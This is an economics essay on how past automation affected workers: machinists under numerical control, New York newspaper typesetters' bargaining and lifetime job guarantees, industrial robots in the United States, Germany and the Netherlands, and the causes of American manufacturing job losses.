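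The economists also compared 722 local labour markets between 1970 and 2000. Where exposure rose by an extra 3 percentage points, the share of the population working in metal manufacturing fell by an extra 3.2 points. The share of people in work hardly changed, because other factories, shops and wholesalers added jobs. Boustan and colleagues conclude that metalworkers moved into those industries. But they compared totals for each place rather than following individuals, so some of the jobs may have gone to people who had never been metalworkers. In the more exposed places, employment rose slightly among women but not among men. David Clingingsmith, one of the three economists, told McEwen that people who lost a good job could end up on a "lower trajectory" even if they adapted.

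Schooling is a poor measure of a machinist's skill, so growing demand for graduates does not refute Braverman. A machinist with a high school diploma and years of training counts as less educated than a new graduate who writes programs. If the graduate takes over the machinist's planning, the factory's average education rises while the machinist's job gets simpler.

Studies of individual plants disagree about whether computerized tools raised or lowered the skill required of operators. Boustan and colleagues cite Keefe (1991), who found that shops with these tools replaced machinists with less skilled machine tenders, and Bartel, Ichniowski and Shaw (2007), who found that plants with them wanted more skill from new operators. *Automation and skill* (Adler, 1987) reviewed earlier research and concluded that automation generally works best when it enhances workers' skills. This conclusion describes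 effective management, which firms did not always practice.

### Who was allowed to write the program

Differences between workplaces help explain the disagreement. In a 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books, B. Kuttner, who ran a tool-and-die business in Michigan, objected that Noble's account did not fit small job shops, which make parts to order. In every successful adoption of numerical control that Kuttner had seen, an experienced machinist was in charge and both planned and supervised the cuts. Kuttner called this "the opposite of deskilling", but conceded that aerospace firms had separated programming from cutting.

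Kuttner also claimed that about 90% of the machines were in job shops. The journalist James Fallows replied with a 1983 survey in which plants with more than 100 employees had 60% of the machines. Small shops were increasing their share, so Kuttner's description may have become more typical later.

Size alone does not explain the difference. Noble compared two large factories that used the same types of CNC machine to make similar products, including aircraft parts. At General Electric's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, only supervisors and programmers could edit programs, and managers often locked the controls. If a program failed on the night shift, when no programmers were on duty, the machine was likely to stand idle until morning.

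At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, all operators learned programming and routinely edited the programs. They changed the order of the cuts, added or removed operations and sometimes restructured a whole program. A programmer then approved the corrected version and stored it for future use. Specialists still wrote most of the programs for complex aircraft parts, but one of them told Noble that "the operator knows best" because the operator has to make the part.

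Noble attributes the difference mainly to bargaining power. The Norwegian metalworkers' union hired government computer scientists in 1971 to study the new systems, and it won a formal say in how firms introduced them. At Lynn, managers feared losing control of the shop floor and upsetting their system of job grades and wages. Programmers there argued that operators lacked the training to program. Two managers at a factory in Connecticut made the same argument to Noble, but when he pressed them, one admitted that they did not want operators to program.

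Kongsberg was unusual even in Norway, and Noble gives no figures for pay or output at the two plants. His comparison shows that a firm could give operators responsibility for programs on these machines, but not how often doing so would be profitable. He also describes an American experiment that offers some evidence that it could be. Machine operators worked without foremen, scheduled their own parts and received some training in programming. Staff turnover, absenteeism and scrapped metal all fell. Management ended the experiment after a few years, saying that it would cost too much to extend the workers' bonus to the rest of the shop. The union's representative said that the company was losing control of the workforce.

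Software companies are now automating the programming too. Fortune (2025) describes a product from CloudNC that takes a three-dimensional drawing of a part and compares hundreds or thousands of ways to machine it to find the most efficient. In a factory run like Lynn, the product would take over part of the programmer's job. In one run like Kongsberg, it could also take over some of the planning that operators had won.

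## Newspaper typesetters who bargained over automation

The Norwegian metalworkers bargained over who would program their new machines. New York's newspaper printers bargained instead over what publishers would pay for permission to automate, because computers could do most of their work without them. Printing counted as manufacturing, but typesetters resemble programmers more than weavers or machinists do, because they worked with text at a keyboard. They were also well paid, and their union was strong enough to hold off computers for more than a decade.

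### From molten metal to the journalist's keyboard

Until the 1880s, printers assembled newspaper pages by hand from separate metal letters. George Arensberg of The New York Times astonished other printers in 1870 by setting about 13 words a minute, according to The Public Domain Review's *Twilight of the Velocipede*. The new rotary presses could print far faster than hand typesetters could supply them with type. *Cold Type* (Hochwald, 1988) traces publishers' investment in typesetting machines to this bottleneck.

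The Linotype was the most successful of these machines. An operator typed at a keyboard, and each keystroke released a small brass mould of one letter. When the moulds filled a line, the machine forced molten metal against them to cast the line as a single strip, called a slug. Other printers arranged the slugs, headlines and advertisements in a page-sized metal frame, and proofreaders checked a trial print.

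The International Typographical Union tried to control the Linotype rather than keep it out. Printers at the New York Tribune, whose publisher had backed the invention, won the exclusive right to operate it. Most printers then learned the machine during an apprenticeship of up to six years, and the union limited the number of apprentices. Hochwald attributes this arrangement to the union's bargaining success, not to the difficulty of the machine. The arrangement kept nearly all women out of the trade. The growing market for newspapers helped keep the men in work.

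Every story still had to be typed twice, once by a reporter on a typewriter and once by a Linotype operator. Three later inventions gradually made the second typing unnecessary.

1. Punched paper tape, which a news agency could prepare elsewhere, ran a Linotype without anyone at its keyboard.
2. Phototypesetting produced columns of text on photographic paper instead of in metal. Printers cut out the columns and pasted them onto a page. They called the new method "cold type" and the old one "hot metal".
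3. Computers stored the text and controlled the phototypesetter. Once journalists wrote and edited on terminals connected to the computer, their own keystrokes produced the finished columns.

Pasting up the page remained a job for printers, until software could arrange whole pages too.

### The strike of 1962–63

In New York the union's local branch, known as Big Six, largely ran the newspapers' composing rooms, where printers set the type and assembled the pages. Freeman writes in *Working-Class New York* (2000) that even the foremen belonged to the union and that it had a virtual veto over automation. Its members could also insist on resetting advertisements that arrived from outside shops ready to print. They melted down the duplicate type immediately, according to *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away* (2019). Vanity Fair's *The Long Goodbye* (2012) puts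 the cost of resetting outside work at $1.2 million a year.

By 1962 the publishers wanted to set stock-market tables from agency tape. They offered a raise of $9.20 a week, while the union's president, Bertram Powers, had lowered his demand from $98 to $38. On December 8 the printers struck four papers, and the owners of four others locked out their workers in support of the struck publishers. About 17,000 newspaper employees were out of work, and most of them were not printers.

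The printers could afford a long strike. Union members across the country voted by 62,913 to 21,869 to give 3% of their earnings to the strike fund. Nine other newspaper unions had joined Powers' alliance, though some of their members resented getting much smaller strike benefits or none. All the publishers except the Daily News had strike insurance, but their alliance broke first, when the New York Post left it and resumed printing in March 1963.

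The strike ended after 114 days. Printers won an increase of $12.63 a week, only $3.43 more than the publishers had offered beforehand. They gained more from the rules on automation. Publishers could use tape within strict limits, but they could not lay anyone off because of it and had to share the savings with the union.

The strike also hurt people who had no say in it. Vanity Fair reports that 350 blind, disabled and elderly newsdealers went out of business, and that hotels and restaurants dismissed 5,000 workers. Four of the city's seven daily papers had disappeared by 1967. The novelist Tom Wolfe, who worked for one of them, blamed the union. But several of the papers had been weak before the strike, and television was already taking their advertising.

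For a few years the union could veto automation. According to Time's *Unions*, when the Post tried to install a typesetting computer, Powers demanded half of the wage savings, and the paper gave up the machine. *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away* recounts that in 1965 the publishers bargained away their right to introduce new forms of automation.

### The 1974 agreement

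Newspapers elsewhere adopted cold type during the 1960s. The Los Angeles Times, which kept unions out, was one of the first to install computers. By 1973 Powers was worried enough to disguise himself as an apprentice and visit a trade show. When he asked about the latest equipment, a salesman told him it could make union printers irrelevant.

Events at the Daily News in May 1974 supported the salesman's claim. After the printers began a slowdown, managers produced the paper without them and locked them out for 18 days. Workers from other unions crossed the picket lines, and some did the printers' work. Helen Zalph, a Daily News printer, recalled in History Matters' *They Have Largely Destroyed The Pride Of Craft* that it looked doubtful "whether we would get back at all".

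That July the union agreed to an eleven-year contract with the Times and the Daily News. The contract gave the publishers an unlimited right to automate. They could reduce the workforce as people left, abolish old work rules, and ignore seniority when they assigned or retrained printers. The printers also gave up the right to strike, even in support of other unions.

In return, every printer on staff was guaranteed a job for life at the current wage, with automatic cost-of-living increases. The guarantee had no retirement age and also covered full-time substitutes. History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation* counts 1,785 people with guarantees, 810 of them at the Times. Each printer also received one six-month paid leave, and those who agreed to retire got a $2,500 bonus. Members approved the contract by 1,009 votes to 41, according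 to Time's *The Press*.

The Times last set an issue on Linotypes on July 2, 1978, and retired 160 of the machines. Its printers took an eight-week course on the new equipment. Former Linotype operators typed advertisements into computers, and the men who had assembled metal pages pasted up paper ones.

The guarantee preserved the printers' pay and security, but most other aspects of their jobs got worse. The composing room became cleaner and quieter, which some of them liked. But their years of training were now of little use, and they had too little to do. Hochwald found printers taking turns to go home early while colleagues clocked them out. Zalph missed the pride and teamwork of the old shop. She also admitted that the new system needed fewer people, since by 1981 half as many printers as before were doing almost double the work.

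The 35 printers Hochwald interviewed in the early 1980s were more worried about keeping their jobs once the contract expired than about the loss of their old skills, which she had expected to matter most to them. They worried even though their job guarantee was meant to outlast the contract. In 1984 the publishers renewed the contract with the guarantee intact.

### Buyouts and the end of recruitment

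Publishers could shrink the workforce faster by paying people to leave. Hochwald found that those who accepted were mainly younger printers, who were entitled to larger payments and had time to start again. Some used the money to open small businesses. Most older men stayed because their wages were about double what they would have received in retirement.

A lifetime guarantee could remain valuable for decades. Detroit newspapers later offered $70,000 each to about 90 printers with similar guarantees if they retired early, according to the Communications Workers of America (CWA). Even adjusted for inflation, that was several times the New York bonus of 1974. Vanity Fair found one printer from the 1974 agreement still on the Times payroll in 2012.

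People who might have entered the trade lost out, as the printers' ages show. When Hochwald visited, their average age was 62, and the youngest printer she met was 42. New York newspapers had taken no apprentices since the 1960s, so recruitment was already declining before the guarantee. The 1974 contract then gave places to the substitutes on the waiting list for permanent jobs and closed the list.

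Many young New Yorkers had never had much chance of joining that list. Apprenticeships usually went to printers' relatives and family friends, and nearly all the printers were white men. Automation created new jobs outside the composing room. Programmers and computer operators at the newspapers joined the Newspaper Guild, the journalists' union. Other companies hired people, mostly women, to type and retrieve data at low pay and without a union.

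Big Six members who worked in the city's commercial print shops had no lifetime guarantee. When work ran short, they shared it. A member who had worked for about nine months, long enough to qualify for state unemployment insurance, gave up the job to someone whose benefits had run out. The union topped up the benefits to about 80% of normal income. About 1,200 printers took part, and those who were working gave about 16% of their wages to fund the top-up. Other printers and the state therefore paid for surplus printers in the commercial shops, whereas the publishers paid for them at the newspapers.

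The agreement also put the union into lasting decline, because the union could no longer strike at the two papers or replace members who retired. In 1986 the national union agreed to merge with the much larger CWA, which represented telephone workers. The agreement weakened other newspaper unions too. Freeman writes that managers could now publish even when most of their workers struck, which helped the Daily News and the Post attack their unions two decades later.

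### The dismissals at Wapping

London's newspaper printers had similar control over production, but they lost it without getting job guarantees in return. In January 1986 Rupert Murdoch's company, News International, moved its newspapers, including The Times and The Sun, to a new plant at Wapping in east London. Journalists there typed their stories directly into computers. The company had equipped the plant in secret and recruited members of the electricians' union to help run it.

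Between 5,000 and 6,000 print workers went on strike, and News International dismissed all of them. They picketed the plant for 54 weeks but could not stop publication. The company distributed the papers by lorry, so railway workers could not block them. When the largest print union tried to disrupt distribution, a court seized its assets under new laws against sympathetic action. The unions gave up in February 1987 without winning back the jobs, and other British newspapers soon adopted the same technology.

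### What gave the New York printers leverage

In 1962 the New York printers could stop the papers because nobody else could or would do their work. The union controlled training, its members included the foremen, and the other newspaper unions stayed off work with them. A newspaper that misses a day also loses that day's sales and advertising for good, because it can't sell the edition later. The owners were rivals, so any paper that reopened early could win readers from the others.

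The printers had lost much of this power by May 1974, when the Daily News came out without them. But their union could still bargain, because the publishers had given up the right to automate freely and a deal would restore it without another long strike. At Wapping, Murdoch already had a working plant and people to run it, so he no longer needed the printers' consent. Timing therefore mattered as much as militancy. If the New York printers had held out for several more years, their publishers might also have been able to automate without their consent.

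Publishers could also afford the guarantee. The printers averaged 62 years old in the early 1980s, so they would have been about 55 when they won it, and retirements would cut the publishers' costs every year. Automation saved enough to pay for surplus printers in the meantime.

New York's dockworkers struck a similar bargain when shipping containers reduced the need for their labour. From 1964, employers guaranteed them at least 1,600 hours' pay a year if they reported regularly for work, and funded this with a charge on each ton of cargo. About 35,000 men were registered to work on the docks in 1954, and by 1989 about 8,000 were moving 50% more goods.

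The city's elevator operators had less to bargain with. They could once bring New York to a halt by striking, but they lost that power when passengers could press the buttons themselves. Between 1950 and 1970 their number fell from more than 24,000 to 11,000. Their union won severance pay, pensions and retraining for some of them but could not save the jobs.

Freeman calls the security that printers and dockworkers won "a magnificent accomplishment of trade unionism", but concedes that the unions could not preserve such jobs for the next generation. The guarantee probably kept few entrants out of jobs, because computers would have eliminated most of the work anyway. It did reserve the remaining work for incumbents, and German manufacturers later protected their existing workers from robots in a similar way. There is a case for dividing the loss this way, because a school-leaver in 1974 could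 still train for another trade, while a printer of 55 had little prospect of finding another job at the same pay. But school-leavers had no vote on the contract and received no compensation for the jobs closed to them.

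## Industrial robots in the United States, Germany and the Netherlands

German manufacturers kept most of their existing workers and hired fewer new ones when they installed industrial robots, much as New York's newspaper publishers had done when they brought in computers. American factory workers had much less protection. Robots spread through the same industries in many countries at about the same time, so economists can compare how similar machines affected workers under different labour laws.

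The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, defines an industrial robot as an automatic machine that its owner can reprogram for different tasks, such as welding, painting, assembling and packing. A power loom does not count, because it can only weave. The number of robots in the United States and western Europe quadrupled between 1993 and 2007. Car makers used 38% of them and electronics firms another 15%.

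### Estimating a town's exposure to robots

In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) compared 722 American commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work. They estimated each zone's exposure to robots from the growth of robots in each of 19 industries and each industry's share of local jobs, because nobody had counted the robots in each zone.

Suppose car makers add 10 robots per 1,000 workers and other industries add none. Exposure then rises by 0.1 × 10 = 1 robot per 1,000 workers in a town where 10% of jobs are in car making, and by 3 in a town where 30% are. The real calculation covers all 19 industries and subtracts the robots that each industry would have bought because its output was growing.

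Acemoglu and Restrepo measured the growth in robots using data from Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in robotics. An American industry might buy robots because of problems that would have reduced employment anyway, such as a dispute with its unions. The same industry is unlikely to have the same problems in the five European countries, so the European figures should mainly reflect improvements in the robots. For a similar reason, they used each zone's mix of industries in 1970, before robots could have changed it. They then used American robot data to scale the results.

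### Why the loss per robot is smaller nationally

Between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of a zone's population with a private-sector job by 0.39 percentage points and hourly wages by 0.77%, compared with a zone that had no exposure to robots. A fall of 0.39 points means 3.9 fewer jobs per 1,000 people. Since many people do not work, one robot per 1,000 workers is about 0.6 robots per 1,000 people. Dividing 3.9 by 0.6 gives roughly six jobs lost per robot.

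Only a little over a third of those jobs were in factories. Most of the others were in construction, shops and personal services, which lost business when factory workers lost jobs or pay.

The local figure overstates the national loss because robots also benefit other places. If robots in Michigan make cars cheaper, the productivity effect can create jobs in Arizona, and shareholders across the country receive some of the profits. Comparing the two states counts Arizona's gain as part of Michigan's loss. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model of trade between zones to correct for this. They estimate that nationally, one more robot per thousand workers lowers the employment-to-population ratio by 0.2 percentage points, or 3.3 jobs per robot, and wages by 0.42%.

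The national figures are less certain than the local ones because they depend on the model's assumptions, such as that a robot does the work of three people and cuts costs by 30%. Reasonable changes to these assumptions make little difference to the results. A 2017 version of *Robots and Jobs* put the losses at 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points for employment and 0.25% to 0.5% for wages. The final estimate was that robots had reduced national employment by about 400,000 jobs by 2007, a small number compared with the millions of factory jobs that disappeared.

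Several checks support the local results. The zones that later had the most exposure to robots were not doing worse than others between 1970 and 1990. The losses remain when Acemoglu and Restrepo leave out Detroit, and when they control for imports from China, which reduced local employment about two and a half times as much as robots did. Industries that adopted more robots also increased their output while employing fewer people, so weak demand for their products is an unlikely explanation. In Bessen's terms, demand did not grow fast enough to make up for the labour the robots saved.

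Men lost more jobs than women, mainly in factories, while women lost jobs mostly in other industries. No education group clearly benefited, not even people with a master's degree or a doctorate. About three-quarters of the additional people without work had stopped looking for it, and more people drew retirement and disability benefits. This suggests incumbents bore part of the loss. But Acemoglu and Restrepo compared places rather than following individuals, so they could not measure how the loss was split between incumbents and entrants.

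### German factories kept their workers and hired fewer young people

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied the same method to 402 German local labour markets between 1994 and 2014. Exposure rose by an average of 4.6 robots per thousand workers, compared with about one in the United States between 1993 and 2007. Parts of the German car industry added more than 100 robots per thousand workers.

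Each robot reduced factory employment by about 1.7 jobs, but other local employers added about two, so total employment hardly changed. Most of the new jobs were in firms that provide other businesses with services such as computing, cleaning and security. Some of them may have been old factory jobs under a new employer. If a car maker hands its cleaning to a contractor, the cleaning jobs move from manufacturing to services in the records. Dauth and colleagues think it conceivable that robots accelerated this kind of outsourcing.

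German social-security records track workers from job to job, so the economists could also work out which groups of workers filled fewer factory jobs. The table shows the estimated effect of one more robot per thousand workers, as a percentage of each sector's employment in 1994.

| Where the workers of 2014 had been in 1994 | Manufacturing | Other industries |
|---|---|---|
| At the same plant | +0.17 | −0.05 |
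| At another plant in the same sector | −0.25 | −0.04 |
| Not yet in the labour market | −0.25 | +0.57 |
| In the other sector, same region | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| In another region | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Out of work | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| **Total** | **−0.47** | **+0.72** |

Manufacturing workers in regions more exposed to robots were more likely to still be at their original plant twenty years later. Fewer of them worked at other plants, partly because fewer had left and partly because other manufacturers had less need of them. The net loss among these workers accounts for less than a fifth of the lost factory jobs. The rest are jobs that outsiders did not get, and more than half of all the lost jobs would have gone to people who started work after 1994.

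The evidence that existing workers stayed is stronger than the evidence that young people lost openings. Dauth and colleagues calculated the uncertainty in two ways. By the stricter method, the rise in the number of workers who stayed at their plant is statistically significant, but the fall in young entrants to manufacturing is not, and neither are the totals for the two sectors. An earlier version of the study, *Adjusting to Robots* (2018), attributed the factory losses entirely to fewer new jobs for young people. It also found that labour's share of total income fell in exposed regions even though productivity rose.

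About three-quarters of the additional incumbent workers who stayed at their plant did so by moving to a different occupation. The new occupations tended to pay more and involve less routine work.

Dauth and colleagues also followed 720,562 manufacturing workers who were between 22 and 44 years old in 1994. They compared people in industries that added 26 robots per thousand workers with people in industries that added 5.5. Over twenty years, people in the more exposed industries spent 171 more days at their original plant. They earned slightly less in total, by about 9% of one year's pay, but this difference could be due to chance.

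Machine operators, whose work robots replaced most directly, lost more than average. Their total earnings over the twenty years fell by about 41% of one year's pay, an average loss of roughly 2% a year. Workers in processing and maintenance lost about half as much. Managers, engineers and scientists gained a little, if anything.

Dauth and colleagues conclude that robots opened a wide gap between people who stayed at their plant and people who had to leave, but the figures do not clearly show this. Workers in exposed industries earned less in total from later employers. They also spent less time with those employers, so the lower total does not prove that the people who left were worse paid.

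Young people changed their education as well as their jobs. Each additional robot per thousand workers raised the share of workers under 30 with a university degree by 0.11 percentage points and lowered the share with an apprenticeship by 0.09 points. In a region with average exposure, that amounts to a rise of half a point in the share with a degree and a fall of 0.4 points in the share with an apprenticeship over twenty years.

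As a group, entrants found more jobs in services than they lost in factories, and Dauth and colleagues suggest that they may have ended up better off. Whether they did depends on who got which job, which the regional totals don't show. A school-leaver who would have become a toolmaker might have gone to university and become an engineer, or might have taken a cleaning job with a contractor.

### Evidence from inside German plants

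A study of individual plants found almost the opposite pattern. *Robots, Occupations, and Worker Age* (Deng, Müller and colleagues, 2023) compared 116 German manufacturing plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018 with plants that had none. Employment rose at the plants with robots, especially for technicians, engineers and managers. The number of workers in simple manual jobs stayed about the same, but more of them left and the plants hired replacements.

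The workforce also became younger. Plants with new robots hired more people under 35, while middle-aged and older workers left at a sharply higher rate. If this pattern held generally, robots would have been a greater threat to existing workers than to new entrants.

Deng and colleagues explain the result with the displacement and new-task effects. Displacement depends on how routine a job is. German survey data show that routine work varies greatly between occupations but little between younger and older people in the same occupation, so robots should displace all ages about equally. New tasks favour younger workers because they tend to learn new methods faster and have more working years left to use their training.

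Both German studies could be right. Plants that buy robots may hire more young people while their competitors without robots hire fewer. Deng and colleagues observed only the first effect, but a study of a whole region counts both. The two studies also cover different kinds of plant. Deng and colleagues left out every plant that already had robots in 2014, which probably excluded most of the large car factories that dominate the earlier period.

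They followed some plants for only a year after the robots arrived, which is too short to show whether the additional hiring lasted. They also acknowledge that a plant expecting strong sales may buy robots and hire people at the same time, so the robots may not have caused the growth.

### Dutch workers at firms that automated

*What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020) follows individual workers in the Netherlands whose own employer has just automated, which the German studies do not do. It uses an official survey in which firms report how much they spend on automation services from outside suppliers. This spending covers far more than robots, including self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service. The data cover 35,567 firms from every private industry except finance between 2000 and 2016.

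Firms tend to automate in bursts. The economists looked for years in which automation took up at least three times its usual share of a firm's costs, and found at least one such year at 10,422 firms. They then studied workers who had been with one of these firms for at least three years when it automated. They compared these workers with others on similar pay in the same industry whose firms automated at least five years later.

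This design avoids a misleading comparison between firms that automate at some point and firms that never do. Firms that automate increase their workforce about 2% a year faster, so the comparison would make automation look good for jobs. Among firms that automated, employment grew more slowly or shrank afterwards.

Incumbent workers lost about 1% of their annual pay in the year of the automation, and the loss grew to 3% by the fifth year. Over the five years, the losses totaled 10% of one year's pay, or about €4,000. In the final version of the study, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025) put the total at 9%.

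Unemployment, disability and welfare benefits replaced about €600, or 15%, of the lost earnings. This was a small share for a country where a dismissed worker could draw unemployment benefit for up to 38 months. But the figure excludes pensions, and some older workers retired early, so their total income probably fell by less than their pay did.

The losses came mainly from time out of work. In the fifth year, incumbents at automating firms had a 12.5% chance of leaving, compared with 8.8% in the comparison group. Over the whole period they spent an average of 13 more days without a job. Bessen and colleagues found no clear fall in daily pay among those working. But 13 days is less than 4% of a year, which seems too little to explain a 10% loss, so daily pay may also have fallen by an amount too small for the study to detect reliably.

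Most incumbent workers kept their jobs, so a minority must have lost considerably more than the €4,000 average. Older workers and employees of small firms had the largest losses, and in the final version of the study, Bessen and colleagues add people with a mid-level education. Even so, *Automatic Reaction*, the first version, concluded that automation displaced far fewer workers than mass layoffs did, and more gradually. The economists found no comparable losses when firms invested in computers.

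### Why similar machines had different effects

Germany and the United States differed less in the number of factory jobs lost per robot than in what happened to jobs outside the factories. The United States lost six jobs per robot, a little over a third of them in factories. That is about two factory jobs per robot, not far from the German figure of 1.7. Dauth and colleagues think the gap was wider, with displacement in Germany about half as large as in the United States, but they too identify services as the key difference. American towns also lost jobs in shops and construction, while German towns gained service jobs.

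Keeping existing workers employed may explain part of this. German car workers who moved to another job in the same plant kept earning a wage and spending it locally. Dauth and colleagues note that robots did not lead to mass layoffs in Germany, which limited the harm to other local businesses.

German workers had several ways to avoid layoffs. Employees of a plant can elect a works council, which has a legal right to a say in how the employer reorganizes work. Councils can also negotiate exceptions to an industry's wage agreement to save jobs. Dauth and colleagues could not measure the councils' influence directly, so they used each region's union membership as a rough guide to how strong workers' position was there.

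In regions where union membership was above the median, twice as many additional people stayed at their plant as elsewhere. One more robot per thousand workers reduced factory employment by 0.26% in these regions and 0.75% in the others. Young people also lost fewer openings where unions were strong (0.13% against 0.42%), so there is no sign that unions protected existing workers by shifting the loss onto new ones. However, these estimates are imprecise, and the two groups of regions may differ in other ways.

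Laws against dismissal cannot be the whole explanation, because the Netherlands had them too. For most of the period, Dutch firms could keep someone on temporary contracts for no more than three years, so nearly all the incumbents in the study would have had permanent contracts. Bessen and colleagues suggest that these workers left gradually partly because they were costly to dismiss. The laws may have delayed departures without preventing them.

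The difference in how incumbent workers fared in Germany and the Netherlands may also be smaller than it looks. The German sample of individual workers excluded anyone over 44 in 1994, and older workers lost the most in the Netherlands. The Dutch study also includes many small firms, where losses were larger. A welder in a large car plant has more other jobs to move into at the same employer than a cashier in a shop with ten employees.

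Training probably made it easier for Germans to change jobs within a plant. Three-quarters of the manufacturing workers whom Dauth and colleagues followed had completed vocational training, usually an apprenticeship. Retraining seems to have mattered less, since Deng and colleagues found no increase in training when plants installed robots. Workers may have been able to take on new tasks because they had completed a broad apprenticeship earlier in life.

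Demand from abroad is another likely cause. Germany exports much of its car production, so its factories could increase output without more demand at home, much as British cotton mills once relied on foreign customers. In the German study, the new service jobs came only from exposure to robots in car making. Dauth and colleagues suggest this may be because large export markets increased the gains from automation, though they do not test the idea.

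Germany also makes robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that its exports of robotic equipment per worker were more than six times those of the United States, so German orders for robots probably supported more work at home than American orders did. They had earlier found that firms adopt robots faster in countries that are short of middle-aged production workers, as Germany was. A factory that cannot find enough welders can install a welding robot without dismissing anyone.

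## American factory job losses and what happened to the workers

Robots account for only a small part of the fall in American factory employment, and economists still disagree about the causes of the rest. This disagreement matters for forecasts of AI's effects because the decline is evidence about automation only to the extent that automation caused it. Economists know more about what happened to the workers.

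### Four falls in employment

Factory employment has gone through four long falls since its peak in 1979, in the monthly figures of the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Fall | Jobs before | Jobs at the lowest point | Later high | Share of lost jobs regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–82 | 19.6 million | 16.7 million | 18.1 million (1989) | 48% |
| 1989–93 | 18.1 million | 16.7 million | 17.6 million (1998) | 68% |
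| 1998–2004 | 17.6 million | 14.3 million | 14.3 million (2004) | 2% |
| 2004–10 | 14.3 million | 11.5 million | 12.8 million (2019) | 47% |

The third fall was unlike the others. Factories lost 3.4 million jobs and regained fewer than 100,000, although total US employment had passed its earlier peak by 2006. Then the financial crisis began. Between January 2000 and January 2010, factories lost 5.8 million jobs, a third of their jobs at the start of that period.

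In the 1980s, factory job losses were mainly in metals, where the world had too much capacity, and in textiles and clothing, which moved to poorer countries. Houseman's *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment* (2018) shows that the small net decline of the 1990s resulted from how workers were classified. Factories took on about a million more workers from temporary-help agencies, whom official statistics count in the service sector. If agency workers were included, factory employment would have risen by about 1% between 1989 and 2000.

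After 2000 every American manufacturing industry lost jobs, and the number of factories and other manufacturing sites fell by 78,000, or 22%, by 2014. German workers whose tasks went to robots could often move to another job in the same plant, but Americans whose plant had closed could not.

Factories added 57,000 jobs between May and September 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *All Employees, Manufacturing*, 2026) and another 13,000 in November (Smith, *November Jobs Report*, 2026). The economist Menzie Chinn doubts that this is much of a recovery. He notes in *A Manufacturing Employment Recovery?* (2026) that figures from the payroll company ADP have hardly moved, and that the number of production workers has grown very little even in the official figures.

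### The argument from productivity

Economists who blame productivity growth start from simple arithmetic. An industry's employment shrinks when its output per worker grows faster than its output.

For decades, official figures showed factory output growing about as fast as the rest of the private sector's, and output per worker growing faster. Hernandez (2018), in *The fall of employment in the manufacturing sector*, reports that output was at least 5% higher than in 2000, with far fewer workers. On this view, manufacturing resembles farming, where machines replaced most of the workers because demand for food is limited. In Bessen's terms, the price elasticity of demand had fallen below 1, meaning that the quantity people bought rose by a smaller percentage than prices fell.

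Houseman replies that one industry distorts the figures. Makers of computers and electronic products account for only about 13% of value added in American manufacturing, but their measured output grew by 19,257% between 1977 and 2016. Output grew by 45% in the rest of manufacturing and by 169% in the rest of the private sector.

The nearly 200-fold rise in computer output includes improvements in quality, so the number of computers made rose by less. Government statisticians count 100 new computers as 115 old ones if buyers will pay 15% more for this year's faster model. Houseman thinks the adjustment is correct, but it makes output per worker a poor guide to automation.

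Suppose a factory's 100 workers make 1,000 computers one year and 1,000 better ones the next, for which buyers will pay 15% more. Statisticians record the second year's output as equivalent to 1,150 of the original computers, a 15% rise in productivity, though the factory has automated nothing and still employs all 100 people. An analyst could then calculate that 87 workers at the new productivity could have produced the original 1,000, and wrongly conclude that productivity growth had eliminated 13 jobs.

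Houseman thinks Michael Hicks and Srikant Devaraj of Ball State University made this mistake in a widely cited report. They calculated that productivity growth had left 3.9 million jobs unfilled in the computer industry between 2000 and 2010, more than five times the number the industry lost.

Houseman repeated the standard calculations without the computer industry.

| Measure | All industries | Without computers |
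|---|---|---|
| Growth of factory output as a share of private-sector growth, 1979–2000 | 97% | 45% |
| The same, 2000–2016 | 63% | 12% |
| Share of the gap in job growth due to slower output growth, 1977–2016 | 15% | 61% |
| Share due to faster productivity growth, 1977–2016 | 85% | 39% |

The gap between job growth in factories and in the private sector as a whole averaged about 2.5 percentage points a year. The last two rows divide up that gap. Leaving out one industry more than halves the share due to productivity.

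The think tank ITIF (2018) points out that official factory output grew by only 15% in the 2000s, compared with an average of about 40% per decade over the previous five decades. If rising productivity had caused the sudden loss of jobs, output should have kept growing strongly.

Even the 39% is not a measure of automation, because output per worker can rise for other reasons. Houseman gives the example of the wooden bedroom and dining-room furniture industry, which lost half its jobs between 1997 and 2007 as Asian imports surged. The economist Thomas Holmes looked at two very large plants that had survived. One had mechanized its finishing and made furniture that customers assembled at home. The other imported all its wooden furniture from China. When the most labour-intensive plants close and the survivors send their labour-intensive steps abroad, average output per worker rises even without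 new machines.

Houseman's arithmetic doesn't show what caused the job losses either. Output might have grown slowly because Americans wanted fewer goods or because foreign factories were supplying them. She has some evidence against the first explanation, because Americans' inflation-adjusted consumption of manufactured goods has grown faster than their consumption of services since 2000.

### Measuring the effect of Chinese imports

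China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Its share of the manufactured goods that Americans bought rose from 2.0% in 2000 to 7.9% in 2007. In a 2013 study, David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimated the effect on jobs by comparing American commuting zones, much as Acemoglu and Restrepo do in their work on robots. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to the years from 2000 to 2019. Like the robot studies, it weights each industry by its share of local jobs, but it measures the rise in imports from China in each industry, as a percentage of American purchases of that industry's goods in an earlier year. To separate the growth of Chinese industry from changes in American demand, it predicts China's exports to the United States from China's exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia.

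The 2013 estimate, which Houseman cites, attributes a quarter of the decline in factory employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese imports. Models of the whole economy give a similar figure. *Globalization, Trade Imbalances, and Labor Market Adjustment*, by Dix-Carneiro, Pessoa and colleagues, attributes 25% of the decline between 2000 and 2014 to China's growth. That estimate would have been half as large if the model had assumed that trade always balances, because a country that pays for its imports with exports also gains factory jobs.

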